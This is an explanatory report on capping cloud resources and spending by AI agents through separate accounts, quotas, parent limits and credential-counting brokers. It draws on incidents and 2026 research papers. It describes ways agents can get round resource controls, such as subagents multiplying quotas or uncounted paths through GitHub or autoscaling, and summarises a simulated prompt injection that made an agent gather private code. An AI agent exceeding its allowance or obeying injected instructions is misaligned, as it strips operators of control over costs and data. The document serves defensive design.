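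According to InfoQ, two defaults made the theft more expensive. The keys had full access to Bedrock, and in 2025 AWS had removed the setting customers used to enable each model, so anyone with the keys could use every model. InfoQ's account comes from the consultant Tobias Schmidt and doesn't include an itemised bill. An AI agent stuck in a loop with the same keys could have made the same calls, though no agent caused this spending.

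The thieves spent about $580 an hour, close to the maximum in the Lambda example. They didn't have to create anything first because the models already run on the provider's machines, and AWS charges for the tokens each call uses. Many accounts rarely create virtual machines, so an operator can set an alert on the call that does it. A thief's model call looks the same as one from the chatbot, so an operator has to base an alert on something else, such as calls to a model that the application never uses or an unusual number of calls.

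AWS Cost Anomaly Detection, which flags unusual spending, would have been little help. It runs about three times a day on data that can be 24 hours old, and it needs ten days of history for a service the customer has just started using. It also didn't cover Claude models on Bedrock, which AWS treated as third-party products, until August (AWS, 2026). InfoQ recommends anomaly detection limited to Bedrock to shorten the delay, but before that change it would have missed these charges completely.

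AWS announced Bedrock Gateway at its re:Invent conference in December 2026. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said that it gives each user, group or application a dollar budget and enforces it before a request reaches the model (quoted in Goldstuck, *AWS re:Invent*). ITPro's *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (2026) adds that administrators can block spending when a limit is reached. Both reports rely on AWS's announcement, so they don't show how exact the enforcement is. The gateway also couldn't limit spending on a stolen key if that key could call the models without going through it.

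A limit on model calls doesn't cover the cloud resources that those calls lead an agent to create. Kelly, writing for Waxell, which sells controls for agents, gives the example of Helicone, a tool that limits the number or cost of calls to model providers. When an agent runs a command that starts a 96-vCPU machine, such a tool records only the few cents of tokens, while AWS bills about $100 a day for the machine. Kelly promotes Waxell's products in the article but concedes that Waxell's own budget policy counts model spending and not the cloud bill.

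If an agent has a $10 limit on its own model use and a cloud key with access to Bedrock, it can call more models with the key. Those charges go to the cloud account and don't count toward the $10 limit.

### Faster billing or blocked requests

Magnus Eriksson, a cloud architect who used to work at AWS, commented on Schmidt's post that AWS should shorten the lag by making billing at least "semi realtime". Willison (2026) goes further in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, arguing that services should cut customers off by default when they reach a limit, because a warning email at midnight doesn't help someone who is asleep while a program spends thousands of dollars. He acknowledges that businesses don't want their applications to fail because of a budget, but expects most to prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000, and would let the others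 opt out.

Willison's argument is strongest for individuals and small companies. A shop that takes in $50,000 an hour on its busiest day could lose more from ten minutes of downtime than from a week of wasted computing. But few experiments are worth an unlimited bill, and an operator can usually give an agent's experiments a separate limit from the shop's.

Schmidt prefers to block expensive requests and treats budgets and anomaly detection only as a backup in case his machine-type rules and launch alerts fail. InfoQ agrees, arguing that existing controls would have blocked the requests in both the DN42 incident and the Bedrock theft.

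This is convincing for the unusual parts of each incident. Nobody at the agency needed the expensive models, so limiting the keys to the chatbot's model would have blocked most of what a thief would want without affecting the agency's work. But the thief could still have called the cheap model as often as the quota allowed, because a permission rule doesn't keep a running total of spending. Faster billing data is one way to get that total.

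Kelly also notes that the public record doesn't show whether the DN42 operator had set up a budget or an alert. The incident is therefore evidence that an agent can spend quickly, but not that a budget failed to stop it. The case against relying on budgets comes from AWS's published update schedule.

One AWS service combines the two approaches. Amazon Braket rents out quantum processors, and AWS's *Amazon Braket introduces spending limits feature for quantum processing units* (2025) describes a spending limit for each device. AWS checks the limit before accepting a task and rejects the task if it would cost more than the remaining budget. AWS can do this because a Braket request specifies how many times to run the circuit, which determines the price, whereas a request for a virtual machine doesn't specify when the machine will stop. The exact price of a Lambda execution isn't known in advance,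 but its maximum is. An execution with 10 GB of memory can run for at most 15 minutes, which costs 15 cents, so a provider could reserve that amount before starting it.

### Automatic action on wrong data

Faster and more forceful controls can do more damage if the billing data is wrong. On 16 July 2026, AWS began showing customers wildly inflated estimates of their bills. The Stack (2026) quotes AWS's own notice, which gives the sequence in Pacific time:

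1. At 7:38 PM on 16 July, the wrong estimates began to appear. A configuration change had broken updates to the data that AWS uses to convert units when it calculates charges.
2. Eight minutes later, AWS's internal alarms detected the anomaly, but they neither stopped the calculation nor alerted the engineers.
3. At 12:19 AM, about four and a half hours after the alarms, AWS learned of the problem from customers.
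4. At noon on 17 July, AWS identified the cause.
5. At 6:00 AM on 18 July, the incorrect display ended, more than 34 hours after it began.

The error affected estimates, not final bills. Some customers saw obviously wrong totals in the trillions of dollars. Others saw large but believable increases, according to The Stack, which are harder for a person or a program to dismiss.

AWS confirmed that the error triggered false budget and anomaly alerts. The error also spread to other companies' software. DoiT (2026), which sells a cost-management tool, warned its customers of misleading cost information in the tool. nocode.tech's *AI Infrastructure Is a House of Cards*, an opinion article, quotes a user with an $18 budget who received three emails in a row after the cost apparently reached $78 million. If that user had configured an action to stop machines, the false estimate could have triggered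 it.

There is no confirmed case of a budget action shutting down a working system that week. *AWS's Billing Bug*, a blog post by the software vendor N2WS, claims that many customers stopped or deleted services in a panic, but names none of them. The claim is plausible and, if true, would mean that people can also take irreversible steps in response to wrong data.

The repair could also have hidden real spending. IsDown's *Inaccurate Estimated Billing Data* (2026), a copy of AWS's status updates, shows that AWS paused the estimates for several hours to prevent further errors. Customers whose figures were normal kept seeing figures from before the pause. If an agent had started spending $600 an hour during that time, a budget would have had no new data showing it. The billing lag therefore varies, and an operator who assumes 24 hours can be wrong when the billing system fails.

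nocode.tech concludes that estimates should inform people but never trigger anything, and that automatic responses should read direct measurements of usage instead. That rule is too strict for an agent's account. A policy that denies new resources after a false alarm delays some work, and an operator can remove it within minutes. Stopping a production database on the same evidence causes an outage, and deleting data may be impossible to undo. An operator can reasonably let an estimate trigger the first of these automatically, and require a check against the number of running machines or functions before the other two.

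## Giving each agent its own account, project or namespace

If only one agent can create resources in an account, the account's quotas become limits on that agent. InfoQ recommends a dedicated account for each agent workload, mainly because an administrator can then forbid expensive machines and unused AI models there without affecting anyone else. Separate accounts would also have prevented the test agents from taking the production system's spare vCPUs overnight, because agents and production would not have shared a quota.

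### Setting up an account on AWS

A company can group its AWS accounts into an organisation and attach service control policies to them. These policies set the most that any principal in an account may do, whatever its own permissions allow. For an agent that runs tests on virtual machines, the set-up could go as follows:

1. The administrator creates an organisational unit, which is a folder of accounts, and a new account inside it for the agent.
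2. Service control policies on the unit deny every service the tests don't need, every region except one, Spot Instances, large machine types and any AI models the agent doesn't use.
3. More policies deny quota requests, automatic quota management, new accounts, long-lived keys and the use of roles in other accounts.
4. The administrator asks AWS for an EC2 quota of 20 vCPUs in the permitted region.
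5. The administrator creates a role for the agent in the new account, and the sandbox obtains short-lived keys for it. No other account grants this role access.
6. Before issuing the first key, the administrator sets alerts on the calls that start machines, run models and create stacks, as InfoQ advises.

With a 2-vCPU container, the boundary B is now 22 vCPUs, down from about 5,800 when the container's key could create Lambda functions in an ordinary account.

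The policies also make chains of roles quicker to check, because they apply to every role that the administrator or the agent creates in the account. Passing a stronger role to a machine doesn't get around them. AWS exempts service-linked roles, which its own services use, and EC2 Auto Scaling launches machines under one by default. An autoscaling group's machines still count towards the 20 vCPUs, but the group might therefore start a machine type that the policies forbid. Denying the creation of such groups prevents this.

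Long lists of permitted machine types and models used to be hard to fit into these policies. In May 2026, AWS doubled the maximum policy size to 10,240 characters and the number of policies an administrator can attach to one unit or account to ten (AWS, 2026).

A separate account makes other controls more useful too. A budget on the account tracks only this agent's spending, and every launch in the API log belongs to the agent or to something it created. An automatic response to an alert can be harsher than in a shared account because it can't interrupt a colleague's work. When the agent's job ends, the administrator can close the whole account instead of finding and deleting each machine, disk and schedule.

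### Projects on Google Cloud and namespaces in Kubernetes

On Google Cloud, the administrator gives the agent a project and a service account that has a role only in that project. Organisation policies can restrict which regions a whole folder of projects can use. Google Cloud also gives a short example script that copies quota settings from one project to another, so the administrator has to choose the values only once.

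In Kubernetes, the administrator creates a namespace and adds a ResourceQuota, which limits the namespace's total processor time, memory, storage and number of pods. The agent gets an identity whose role is valid only in that namespace. If the quota covers processor limits, Kubernetes rejects any pod that would exceed the total or that has no processor limit of its own. Even the built-in administrator role for a namespace doesn't include permission to change the quota.

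The ResourceQuota counts Kubernetes objects and what pods request, so it misses most of what a pod creates through a cloud API:

- Virtual machines, functions, databases and storage buckets don't count, even if a pod in the namespace created them.
- The quota can limit the number of load balancers but not the traffic they carry.
- Some clusters run programs that turn an object in the namespace into a cloud database. The quota can limit the number of those objects but not the size of each database.

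A pod in a namespace limited to 20 vCPUs could still have started 240 vCPUs on EC2 with the DN42 agent's key. On some clusters a pod can use the role of the machine it runs on, so it may have a cloud credential that nobody meant to give it. The namespace therefore limits an agent only if the pod has no cloud credential, or if the credential is for an account with its own limits.

### Lowering a quota

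The remedy depends on setting quotas low enough for one agent, and Google Cloud customers can do this themselves. One Google Cloud example cuts a project's quota for TPUs (Google's AI processors) from 20 to 10 in each region. To prevent accidental cuts, Google's command-line tool requires an extra flag to reduce a limit by more than 10% or below current use. Cutting a quota from 200 CPUs to 20, for example, requires the flag.

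The AWS quota API, like the console form, accepts only increases. In Classmethod's *I Tried Lowering the Overage Limit for Kiro (Enterprise Contract)* (2026), a developer describes trying to lower a limit on Kiro, AWS's AI coding tool, from $420 to $200 a user. The API returned the error "You must provide a quota value greater than the current quota value". The developer opened a support case on 13 July 2026, and the lower limit was in place three days later. A user on AWS re:Post, AWS's question-and-answer site, also recommends opening a support case to lower a quota.

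Neither source shows that Support would lower every quota or set one below its default. The Kiro limit may have been above its default, since Classmethod had tried raising it earlier. A customer with 20 new accounts would need 20 changes for each service, and a three-day wait is too long for an agent that has to start the same day.

The gap matters less for EC2, where the default of 5 standard vCPUs is already low. Lambda is the harder case because its default of 1,000 executions allows about 5,790 vCPUs. If an agent doesn't need Lambda, a service control policy removes the whole term. If it does, the administrator can use up most of the quota on purpose:

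1. Create an empty function that the agent may not run, edit or delete.
2. Reserve 900 of the 1,000 executions for it. AWS doesn't charge for the reservation but requires that 100 executions stay unreserved.
3. Deny the agent permission to change reservations.

The agent can then use at most 100 executions, or about 579 vCPUs. That is 90% less than before but still far more than 20. Doing the same on EC2 is expensive, since AWS charges for reserved capacity as if the machines were running.

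A new AWS account starts with reduced Lambda quotas, but AWS raises them automatically in response to the agent's own usage. Denying quota requests doesn't prevent this, because AWS makes the change without a request.

Splitting a company's work among accounts can enlarge the total resource boundary, because each account has its own set of default quotas. Twenty established accounts with the default Lambda quota could run about 115,800 vCPUs in one region, compared with 5,790 for 20 agents sharing one account. To prevent this, the administrator has to deny unneeded services before creating the accounts.

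### Dividing 400 vCPUs among 20 agents

Suppose an organisation is willing to run 400 vCPUs in total for 20 agents, each with its own account. At the price of the DN42 agent's machines, 400 vCPUs cost about $430 a day.

If 20 agents each have a quota of 20 vCPUs, their total can't exceed 400. But agents are rarely all busy at once. If four have large test runs and the other 16 are idle, the four can use only 80 vCPUs between them. A job that needs 60 vCPU-hours takes three hours, although the organisation would have paid for enough machines to finish it in one. Unused quota isn't billed, so the waste is mainly waiting time.

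With a limit of 60 vCPUs each, that job finishes in an hour, but the 20 accounts together could run 1,200 vCPUs, at about $1,300 a day. The total passes 400 when a seventh agent reaches its limit. If each agent needs its full 60 vCPUs a tenth of the time, independently of the others, seven or more will do so at once about 0.24% of the time, or 21 hours a year. If each needs them a quarter of the time, that rises to 21%.

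The assumption that agents fail independently is weak, because 20 agents may run the same model with the same instructions, start on the same nightly schedule and hit the same bug. A faulty update that makes one agent start machines in a loop could affect all 20 within minutes, and at 60 vCPUs each the organisation then pays for 1,200. A limit of 60 each is reasonable if the organisation can afford that total for as long as it takes somebody to react.

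Either division also needs the restriction to one region, since 20 vCPUs each in ten regions would allow 4,000.

### A limit over all the accounts

A parent limit applies to the combined use of several accounts and blocks any launch that would exceed it. It would let each agent use up to 60 vCPUs without letting all of them together use 1,200.

| Division | Most for one agent | Most for all 20 | Highest cost per day |
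|---|---|---|---|
| 20 each | 20 vCPUs | 400 vCPUs | $430 |
| 60 each | 60 vCPUs | 1,200 vCPUs | $1,300 |
| 60 each, with a parent limit of 400 | 60 vCPUs | 400 vCPUs | $430 |

The parent limit caps the total but doesn't guarantee any agent a share. If six agents take 360 vCPUs and a seventh takes the last 40, the other 13 get none until somebody stops a machine. Kueue, a job-queueing add-on for Kubernetes, gives each queue its own quota and lets it borrow what other queues aren't using, up to a set limit. An administrator could use it to guarantee each agent 20 vCPUs and let it borrow another 40, but only for jobs that go through Kueue.

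Among the large cloud providers, Oracle has the clearest parent limit. An Oracle customer divides its cloud into compartments, which can contain other compartments. According to Oracle's *Quota Policy Syntax*, use in a subcompartment counts towards the compartment above it, and a quota on the parent overrides those on its children. An example in Oracle's *Database Quotas* divides a parent's allowance of three processors among its subcompartments. An agent therefore can't raise its limit by creating compartments under its own, whereas each new AWS account comes with new quotas.

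Customers can also set these limits as low as they like. Oracle (2023) distinguishes service limits, which Oracle sets, from compartment quotas, which the customer's administrators set. A "zero" statement removes access to a resource, so one policy can forbid one kind of machine and cap the number of another.

The administrator still has to check which unit the quota uses and where it applies. Oracle counts processor cores for the machines in its examples, and each core provides two vCPUs, so the parent limit should be 200 cores and each agent's limit 30. Some quotas also apply separately to each availability domain, a group of data centres within a region. In a region with three domains, a parent limit of 200 cores would allow 600 cores, or 1,200 vCPUs, the total it was supposed to prevent. The administrator can add a condition that limits the quota to one named domain and set the quotas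 for the others to zero.

Azure offers something less direct. With Microsoft's *Azure Quota Groups*, a customer can move unused quota between subscriptions through a common pool, without Microsoft's approval for each transfer. Azure still checks each launch against the quota of the individual subscription, not against the group's combined use. An organisation that starts with 400 vCPUs in the pool could move 60 to a busy agent's subscription for an afternoon and take them back when its machines have stopped, but the total would stay at 400 unless Microsoft approved an increase.

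A person or program has to make each transfer and can withdraw only quota that the agent isn't using. The feature covers only computing infrastructure, and only customers with an Enterprise Agreement can use it, apart from Microsoft's own subscriptions.

Azure also has a newer compute limit that a host subscription shares with guest subscriptions, according to *getSharedLimit* (2026), part of the documentation for Pulumi, a tool that manages cloud resources from code. Pulumi's *SharedLimit* (2026) shows that the customer creates one for a region and a family of machines. This would be a true parent limit for virtual machines if Azure checks the combined use of host and guests at each launch, but neither page explains how Azure enforces it.

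The limits that AWS lists for an organisation cover accounts, policies and similar items, not computing power. Google Cloud has a few quotas that cover a folder or a whole organisation, and customers can lower them.

### The case that existing controls are enough

According to InfoQ, Schmidt advises putting the guardrails in place before giving an agent any autonomy. InfoQ adds separate accounts and short-lived keys to this advice and concludes that "none of this requires new tooling".

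The provider enforces these limits before creating a resource, and the operator has no extra software to write or run. The limits also hold against a thief who takes the key out of the sandbox, provided the key does not work in other accounts. A policy in place from the first day avoids the delay of waiting for a budget to apply one after a theft has begun.

However, InfoQ underrates the quota by relying on denying large machines. A low quota in a separate account does more to limit total vCPUs, because sixty small machines can have as many vCPUs as the DN42 agent's five large ones.

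### Shared production systems and outside services

An agent that repairs production systems has to act in the production account. Suppose it has its own account, limited to 20 vCPUs, and a second role that can change the settings of the website's autoscaling group in production. The 20-vCPU limit covers only the experiments the agent runs in its own account. If it raises the group's minimum from 10 machines to 100, the new machines count towards production's quota and bill.

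Reading data can also cost another account money. If the agent downloads files from a production bucket on S3, AWS normally charges the bucket's owner for the requests and the traffic. If the job allows it, an administrator can let the agent use existing production resources but not create or enlarge them. If the agent must also scale production up, something needs to check the amount in each request, such as a broker that holds the production credential.

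The agent's own cloud account does not limit its use of keys for other companies' services. A coding agent usually has access to GitHub, and a push to a repository often starts automated tests on machines that GitHub or the company runs. A push that starts 50 jobs on 4-vCPU machines uses 200 vCPUs without any call to the agent's cloud account. Those jobs may have deployment keys for production, in which case B includes the production quotas again.

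Each agent also needs a separate account, or its equivalent, on every outside service it uses, such as an Anthropic API workspace that holds only that agent's key. Some services can limit individual users. The Kiro limit that Classmethod lowered, for example, caps extra charges separately for each user's subscription. At $0.04 a credit, $200 buys 5,000 credits beyond the monthly allowance. Classmethod recommends the limit as protection against long unattended runs but didn't test what happens when a user reaches it.

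### The number of accounts

AWS allows an organisation 10 accounts by default, and sometimes fewer if the organisation is new, so a company with 20 agents has to request a higher limit before it can give each one its own account. AWS grants up to 50,000 accounts to customers who qualify. Since August 2026, administrators have been able to see their limit and usage in the quota console, according to AWS (2026), whereas previously they had to ask AWS.

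These limits are a minor inconvenience for 20 long-lived agents, but they matter more to a company that wants a fresh account for every task. After a short burst, AWS accepts one request for a new account every ten seconds, so 1,000 accounts take almost three hours. Closing accounts is slower, because in any 30 days an organisation can close only 250 accounts or 20% of its total, whichever is higher, up to a maximum of 1,000. A company with 300 accounts can therefore close about eight a day.

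Closed accounts also continue to count towards the limit for 90 days, according to AWS re:Post. At eight closures a day, more than 700 closed accounts would count towards it at any time.

Most companies that run many short tasks would have to reuse a pool of accounts. The operator must then clean each account between tasks, in the order described earlier. If a cleanup misses a 16-vCPU machine, the next agent starts with only 4 of its 20 vCPUs.

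### Agents that start other agents

An agent may start subagents to work on parts of a task in parallel. If each agent gets an account with 20 vCPUs, the total grows with every generation. If one agent starts ten subagents and each of those starts ten more, the 111 agents have 2,220 vCPUs in total. An administrator would normally deny agents permission to create accounts, but the total can grow in the same way if a program that assigns accounts from a pool accepts requests from subagents.

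Hosted sandboxes multiply in the same way. Each AgentCore session has a strict cap, but the service allows 5,000 active sessions by default, so an agent that can start sessions could reach 10,000 vCPUs without creating any machines through EC2.

Keeping all the subagents in the first agent's account limits the total to 20 vCPUs. But all the agents share one quota again, so a subagent stuck in a loop can take every machine the others need.

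## Counting at the point where the credential is used

An agent that has to work in a shared account needs a counter other than the account's quota. The operator can put one in a broker, a service outside the sandbox that holds the real credential and approves or refuses each of the agent's requests. Several sandbox platforms already keep the key outside the sandbox and add it to outgoing requests, but they don't count what those requests create.

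### Hiding a key and limiting its use

Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes programs called outbound handlers, which run outside the sandbox and intercept its network traffic. The agent's code sends an ordinary request without a key, and the handler attaches the key before forwarding it. Schmid's *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (2026) applies the same method to GitHub's command-line tool in a sandbox hosted by Google. The tool checks for a token before it runs, so the agent sets the token to "dummy", and a proxy replaces it with the real one on the way to GitHub. Each AWS request carries a signature computed from the secret key, so a proxy for AWS has to sign every request itself.

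Like Anthropic's GitHub proxy, this protects the key from theft. In the $14,000 Bedrock case, the attackers would have found no keys to copy, but they could still have sent calls through the proxy while they controlled the machine.

Hiding the key doesn't make the agent's boundary B any smaller. Cloudflare's published example handler adds a token to every request to one host, regardless of what the request does. If that host were EC2's API, the agent could start the same machines as an agent holding the key. Google warns users of its managed agents that an agent may use any credential it can access, and advises them to provide only credentials whose full scope they are willing to grant.

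A platform can also limit what a credential gives access to. According to Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment*, the sandbox has no network access by default, and the operator lists the domains it may reach. When an operator attaches cloud storage, the sandbox receives a token for only the chosen directories. These rules limit which resources the agent can reach, but a token that permits writing to a directory doesn't limit how much the agent writes there.

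A proxy is still a good place for a counter. Cloudflare wants its handlers to identify the sandbox behind each call, apply that sandbox's rules and record the call. A counter also needs a stored total for each agent and a way to convert each request into an amount of computing power.

### How a counting broker works

Suppose an operator gives an agent an allowance, which is the most vCPUs it may have at one time. A counting broker could handle the agent's machines as follows:

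1. **Request.** The agent asks for machines. The broker identifies the agent by its sandbox's network connection, since the agent could write any name in the request.
2. **Estimate.** The broker works out the most vCPUs that the request could lead to. If it can't, it refuses the request.
3. **Reservation.** In one database transaction, the broker adds that amount to the agent's total, provided the new total stays within the allowance.
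4. **Creation.** The broker calls the cloud API with its own credential. It includes a unique request number and a tag with the agent's name.
5. **Confirmation.** The broker stores the new machines' identifiers with the reservation. If the provider definitely refused the request, the broker cancels the reservation.
6. **Settlement.** When the agent asks to delete a machine, the broker sends the call, waits until the provider reports that the machine has terminated and only then reduces the total.
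7. **Comparison.** Every few minutes, the broker lists the machines that exist in the account and compares them with its records.

The broker makes the reservation before it creates the machine because, if it created the machine first, it could crash before counting it. For the same reason, it subtracts a machine from the total only after deleting it. With this order, a failure can make the total too high and cause an unnecessary refusal, but it shouldn't make the total too low.

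The comparison finds changes that didn't pass through the broker, such as a machine shutting itself down or somebody starting one with another key. Cloud APIs can take time to show recent changes, so the broker shouldn't reduce the total just because a machine is missing from one list. He and Yu name this delay as a limitation of their own broker's checks on live systems.

A broker also keeps running after the agent's session ends, so it can terminate machines at a deadline. If it accepts an agent's requests for eight hours and ends every machine within two hours of its start, an allowance of 32 vCPUs permits at most 32 × 10, or 320, vCPU-hours.

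### An allowance of 32 vCPUs

In this example, all the machines have 4 vCPUs. The agent and its subagents share one allowance.

| Time | Event | vCPUs counted | vCPUs running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The agent has four machines | 16 | 16 |
| 9:05 | Two subagents each ask for three more, and the broker accepts one request | 28 | 16 |
| 9:06 | EC2 starts the three machines, and the broker crashes before it records them | 28 | 28 |
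| 9:08 | The broker restarts and finds the machines | 28 | 28 |
| 10:00 | The agent deletes its first four machines | 12 | 12 |
| 10:05 | The agent creates an autoscaling group with one machine and a maximum of four | 32 | 16 |

**Simultaneous requests.** At 9:05 each subagent asks for 12 vCPUs. A broker that checked the total and added to it in separate steps might read 16 for both requests, find that 28 is within the allowance each time and start all six machines, bringing the total to 40. The transaction prevents this by making the check and the addition a single step. One request raises the total to 28, and the broker refuses the other because it would raise the total to 40. The second subagent could still have one machine.

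If the broker crashes before recording EC2's response, it restarts with a reservation that has no result, and its records don't show whether EC2 received the request. If EC2 had already created the machines, cancelling the reservation would leave the broker counting 16 vCPUs while 28 were running. The agent could then start another 16, for a total of 44. To avoid this, the broker sends the request again with the same number, which AWS calls a client token. EC2 recognises the repeat and returns the three existing machines without starting new ones. If EC2 never received the first request, it starts the machines now. For a provider without this feature, the broker has to keep the reservation until the account's inventory shows whether the machines were started.

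The call that creates an autoscaling group passes through the broker, but the group's later launches don't, so the broker has to count the group at its maximum size from the start. AWS can briefly exceed that maximum by one machine, or by 10% in larger groups, while it rebalances machines between data-centre zones. To allow for this, the broker should count this group as five machines, or 20 vCPUs.

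The agent then has no allowance left, although only 16 vCPUs are running. It can free some by lowering the group's maximum, and any request to raise the maximum counts as a request for more machines. An operator who wants to waste less of the allowance could forbid autoscaling groups and make the agent request each machine, but AWS would then stop replacing failed machines.

Lambda functions need the same treatment, because a schedule can run them without going through the broker. A function with 10,240 MB of memory and a concurrency limit of five counts as 29 vCPUs. Without a concurrency limit, it could use all 1,000 of the account's concurrent executions, so the broker should refuse to create it.

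### What three published designs count

Three papers from 2026 build or propose parts of such a broker. Each of them keeps track of something different.

The broker in He and Yu's *Sovereign Execution Broker* keeps track of approvals. The agent never holds a credential that can change production systems. It proposes a change, such as opening port 443 of a firewall to one range of addresses. A separate service compares the proposal with company policy and signs a certificate for exactly that change. Before acting, the broker checks that:

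- the signature is valid and the certificate hasn't expired
- the request matches the certificate
- nobody has revoked the approval or changed the policy
- the live system hasn't changed too much since the approval

The broker also stores the certificate's one-time number in a database that rejects duplicates, so nobody can use the certificate twice. It then obtains a temporary session for that action on that resource. The session lasts 60 seconds on Kubernetes and 15 minutes on AWS, the shortest time AWS allows. Where AWS policies can't express a condition, such as an exact port for this kind of request, a proxy compares the request's contents with the certificate.

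A short session doesn't limit how many machines an agent can start. An agent with a session that permits RunInstances could repeat the call for 15 minutes, so a broker that counts machines has to send the call itself. The broker that He and Yu describe doesn't total the machines allowed across certificates, so it would accept a thousand certificates for one small machine each, unless the service that signs them kept a total.

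Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, count how long an agent holds extra permissions. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and borrows others for a limited time. Each minute of borrowing uses up part of a budget that refills gradually. The paper suggests weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. A minute uses up more of the budget if the agent makes many requests, or if it comes close to combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out. An agent may never hold all three, whatever its budget. When the budget reaches zero, the service that issues credentials withdraws every borrowed permission.

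The paper traces this idea to a 2004 report by JASON, which proposed that intelligence staff use tokens to get risky access to documents. The paper's most useful addition for resource limits is that subagents share their parent's budget, so an agent can't get a larger budget by starting more of them.

Under this scheme, permission to launch machines uses the same amount of budget per minute whether the agent starts one machine or a hundred, and the machines keep running after the permission ends. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their budget limits exposure rather than harm. They recommend either a fixed prohibition or separate approval for each use when misuse can't be undone.

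Zhu and Wang come closest to counting resources. Their system handles each acquisition in six stages:

1. **Propose.** The system checks whether the agent may ask for this resource.
2. **Reserve.** It sets aside the money or other inputs that the purchase will use.
3. **Dispatch.** A broker sends the request to the provider.
4. **Quarantine.** Whatever the provider returns goes into a vault that the agent can't reach.
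5. **Resolve.** The broker asks the provider what the resource can actually do, including its role and network access.
6. **Activate.** The system checks the resource against the policy together with everything the agent already has. If it passes, the agent receives a reference that works only through the broker.

In the earlier example of four free workers, the system traces all four aliases to the same controller, so it can activate one worker and leave three in quarantine. Issuing the agent a new grant under the same policy doesn't reset the count.

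In another example, an agent buys a credential, gets a refund and buys a second one, although the policy allows only one at a time. A spending counter returns to zero after the refund, but the first credential still works. Zhu and Wang's system stops counting the old credential only when there is reliable evidence that nobody can use it. A broker that counts virtual machines needs the same rule, because neither a refund nor the agent's claim to have deleted a machine proves that the machine has stopped.

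### What the tests measured

He and Yu tested a prototype with live AWS and Kubernetes services and ran each configuration 5,000 times.

| Measure | Kubernetes | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Median delay added by the broker | 28.2 ms | 136.9 ms |
| Delay exceeded by 1% of requests | 47.1 ms | 284.1 ms |
| Highest rate, requests per second | 820 | 240 |

About 62% of the AWS delay came from reading the firewall's current state. The rate stopped at 240 because AWS refused to issue temporary credentials any faster. The paper gives the median time for one of these credentials as 46.7 ms in its tables but 105.2 ms in its text, so the breakdown of the delay is less reliable than the total.

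The researchers also submitted nine kinds of invalid request, 1,000 of each, and the broker rejected them all. They simulated 50 crashes. In the 25 that occurred before the broker called the target system, nothing changed. In the other 25, the broker used a request number to find out what had happened and made no duplicate changes. This result supports the recovery step in the 32-vCPU example, but the crashes were simulated, and the requests edited firewall rules and Kubernetes objects. None of the tests created virtual machines or kept a running total.

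Zhu and Wang wrote 60 test cases covering paid services, API quotas, computing environments, credentials and child agents. The system accepted all 20 benign cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, and a separately written checking program gave the same results.

In a further test, which used Docker, the researchers took the parts of Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, that send tool calls, and ran one valid case and eight faulty ones through each. The faults included an unregistered tool, a missing permit and a container whose settings changed after the check. Both valid cases ran to completion, and none of the 16 faulty ones caused an unauthorized start. The broker created real containers in 12 of the 18 cases. No language model chose the calls, and the containers had no network access.

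The perfect scores show that the program follows its own rules on cases its designers anticipated, but not how often a real agent would find a way around them. Even if the 40 unsafe cases were a random sample of attacks, rejecting all 40 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%. Zhu and Wang base their general safety claims on proofs rather than these scores, and the proofs assume, among other things, that every acquisition passes through the broker.

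Docker is also easier to check than a cloud because it has separate commands for creating and starting a container, which lets the broker inspect a container before any of its code runs. EC2's RunInstances does both at once, so the machine boots, runs its start-up script and begins to cost money before the broker can inspect it. For clouds, Zhu and Wang suggest creating the machine disabled, without a network route, or behind a gateway that withholds access. On EC2, a broker could launch the machine without a role and attach one after the check.

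None of this has been tested, because no cloud resources were launched. On a live cloud, inventory lists can lag, calls can be throttled, and the provider's own services can launch resources. The provider can also fulfil only part of a request. If a broker reserves vCPUs for ten machines and EC2 has capacity for only six, the broker has to detect the shortfall and release the vCPUs reserved for the other four.

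Parkinson and colleagues have no prototype, but they simulated a coding agent with a budget of 600 units that refills by 5 a minute. Fixing a failed build used 93 units when the agent borrowed write access for six minutes. It would have used 240 if the agent had asked for read and write access for 20 minutes at the start. In a simulated attack, a malicious instruction made the agent collect private code, and it got access to eight repositories before the budget ran out. A fixed rule, not the budget, stopped it from publishing the code. The researchers chose the numbers to show how the design behaves and say the simulation is not an empirical result. They also leave open whether a model would choose actions that use fewer units if it could see how many each one uses.

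### What a broker costs to run

**Every path has to pass through the broker.** Parkinson and colleagues call this the most demanding of their assumptions. Zhu and Wang exclude general shell commands, direct network access and the Docker socket from their guarantee, although most coding agents have a shell. The count is still accurate with a shell if the sandbox contains no other credential and its network reaches only the broker. Cloudflare and Google Cloud offer network rules that can enforce the network restriction. But if the operator also allows access to GitHub, a push can start test machines that the broker doesn't count. Machines that the broker creates are also outside the sandbox, so a role attached to one could be used to create uncounted resources.

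He and Yu therefore also close the paths on the provider's side. Their AWS design uses organisation-wide policies to deny high-risk changes unless the request comes from the broker's role or a session the broker issued. This protects the account even if an agent finds an old key in a repository.

Delay matters little when creating resources. The extra 137 ms is small next to the tens of seconds a virtual machine usually takes to start. Keeping 1,000 Lambda executions busy takes slightly more than one request a second, far below the 240 that the AWS prototype handled. An agent that reads thousands of small files a second would be slowed badly, but the operator can give it a read-only token for those files and send only creation requests through the broker.

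**Each service needs its own counting code.** The broker can convert a RunInstances request to vCPUs with a table of machine types. CloudFormation, which the DN42 agent used, is much harder because one call can create machines, functions and load balancers from a template. The broker would have to interpret the template or refuse the service. He and Yu's prototype has about 4,200 lines of code and issues credentials for two platforms, but has no counting code. Refusing every unsupported service is safe, but it blocks legitimate work, and each exception a team adds lets the agent create resources that the broker doesn't count.

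**The broker becomes a target.** It holds the credential that all the agents depend on, so an attacker who controls it can ignore every allowance. An outage also stops every agent's work, and He and Yu describe their broker as a single point of failure. Agents can't delete machines during an outage either, though 32 vCPUs of the type the DN42 agent chose cost only about $35 a day. The provider's quota is a useful second limit. If the allowances of all agents add up to 160 vCPUs and everything else in the account uses 40, a quota of 200 in the only permitted region would stop a hijacked broker from exceeding that total.

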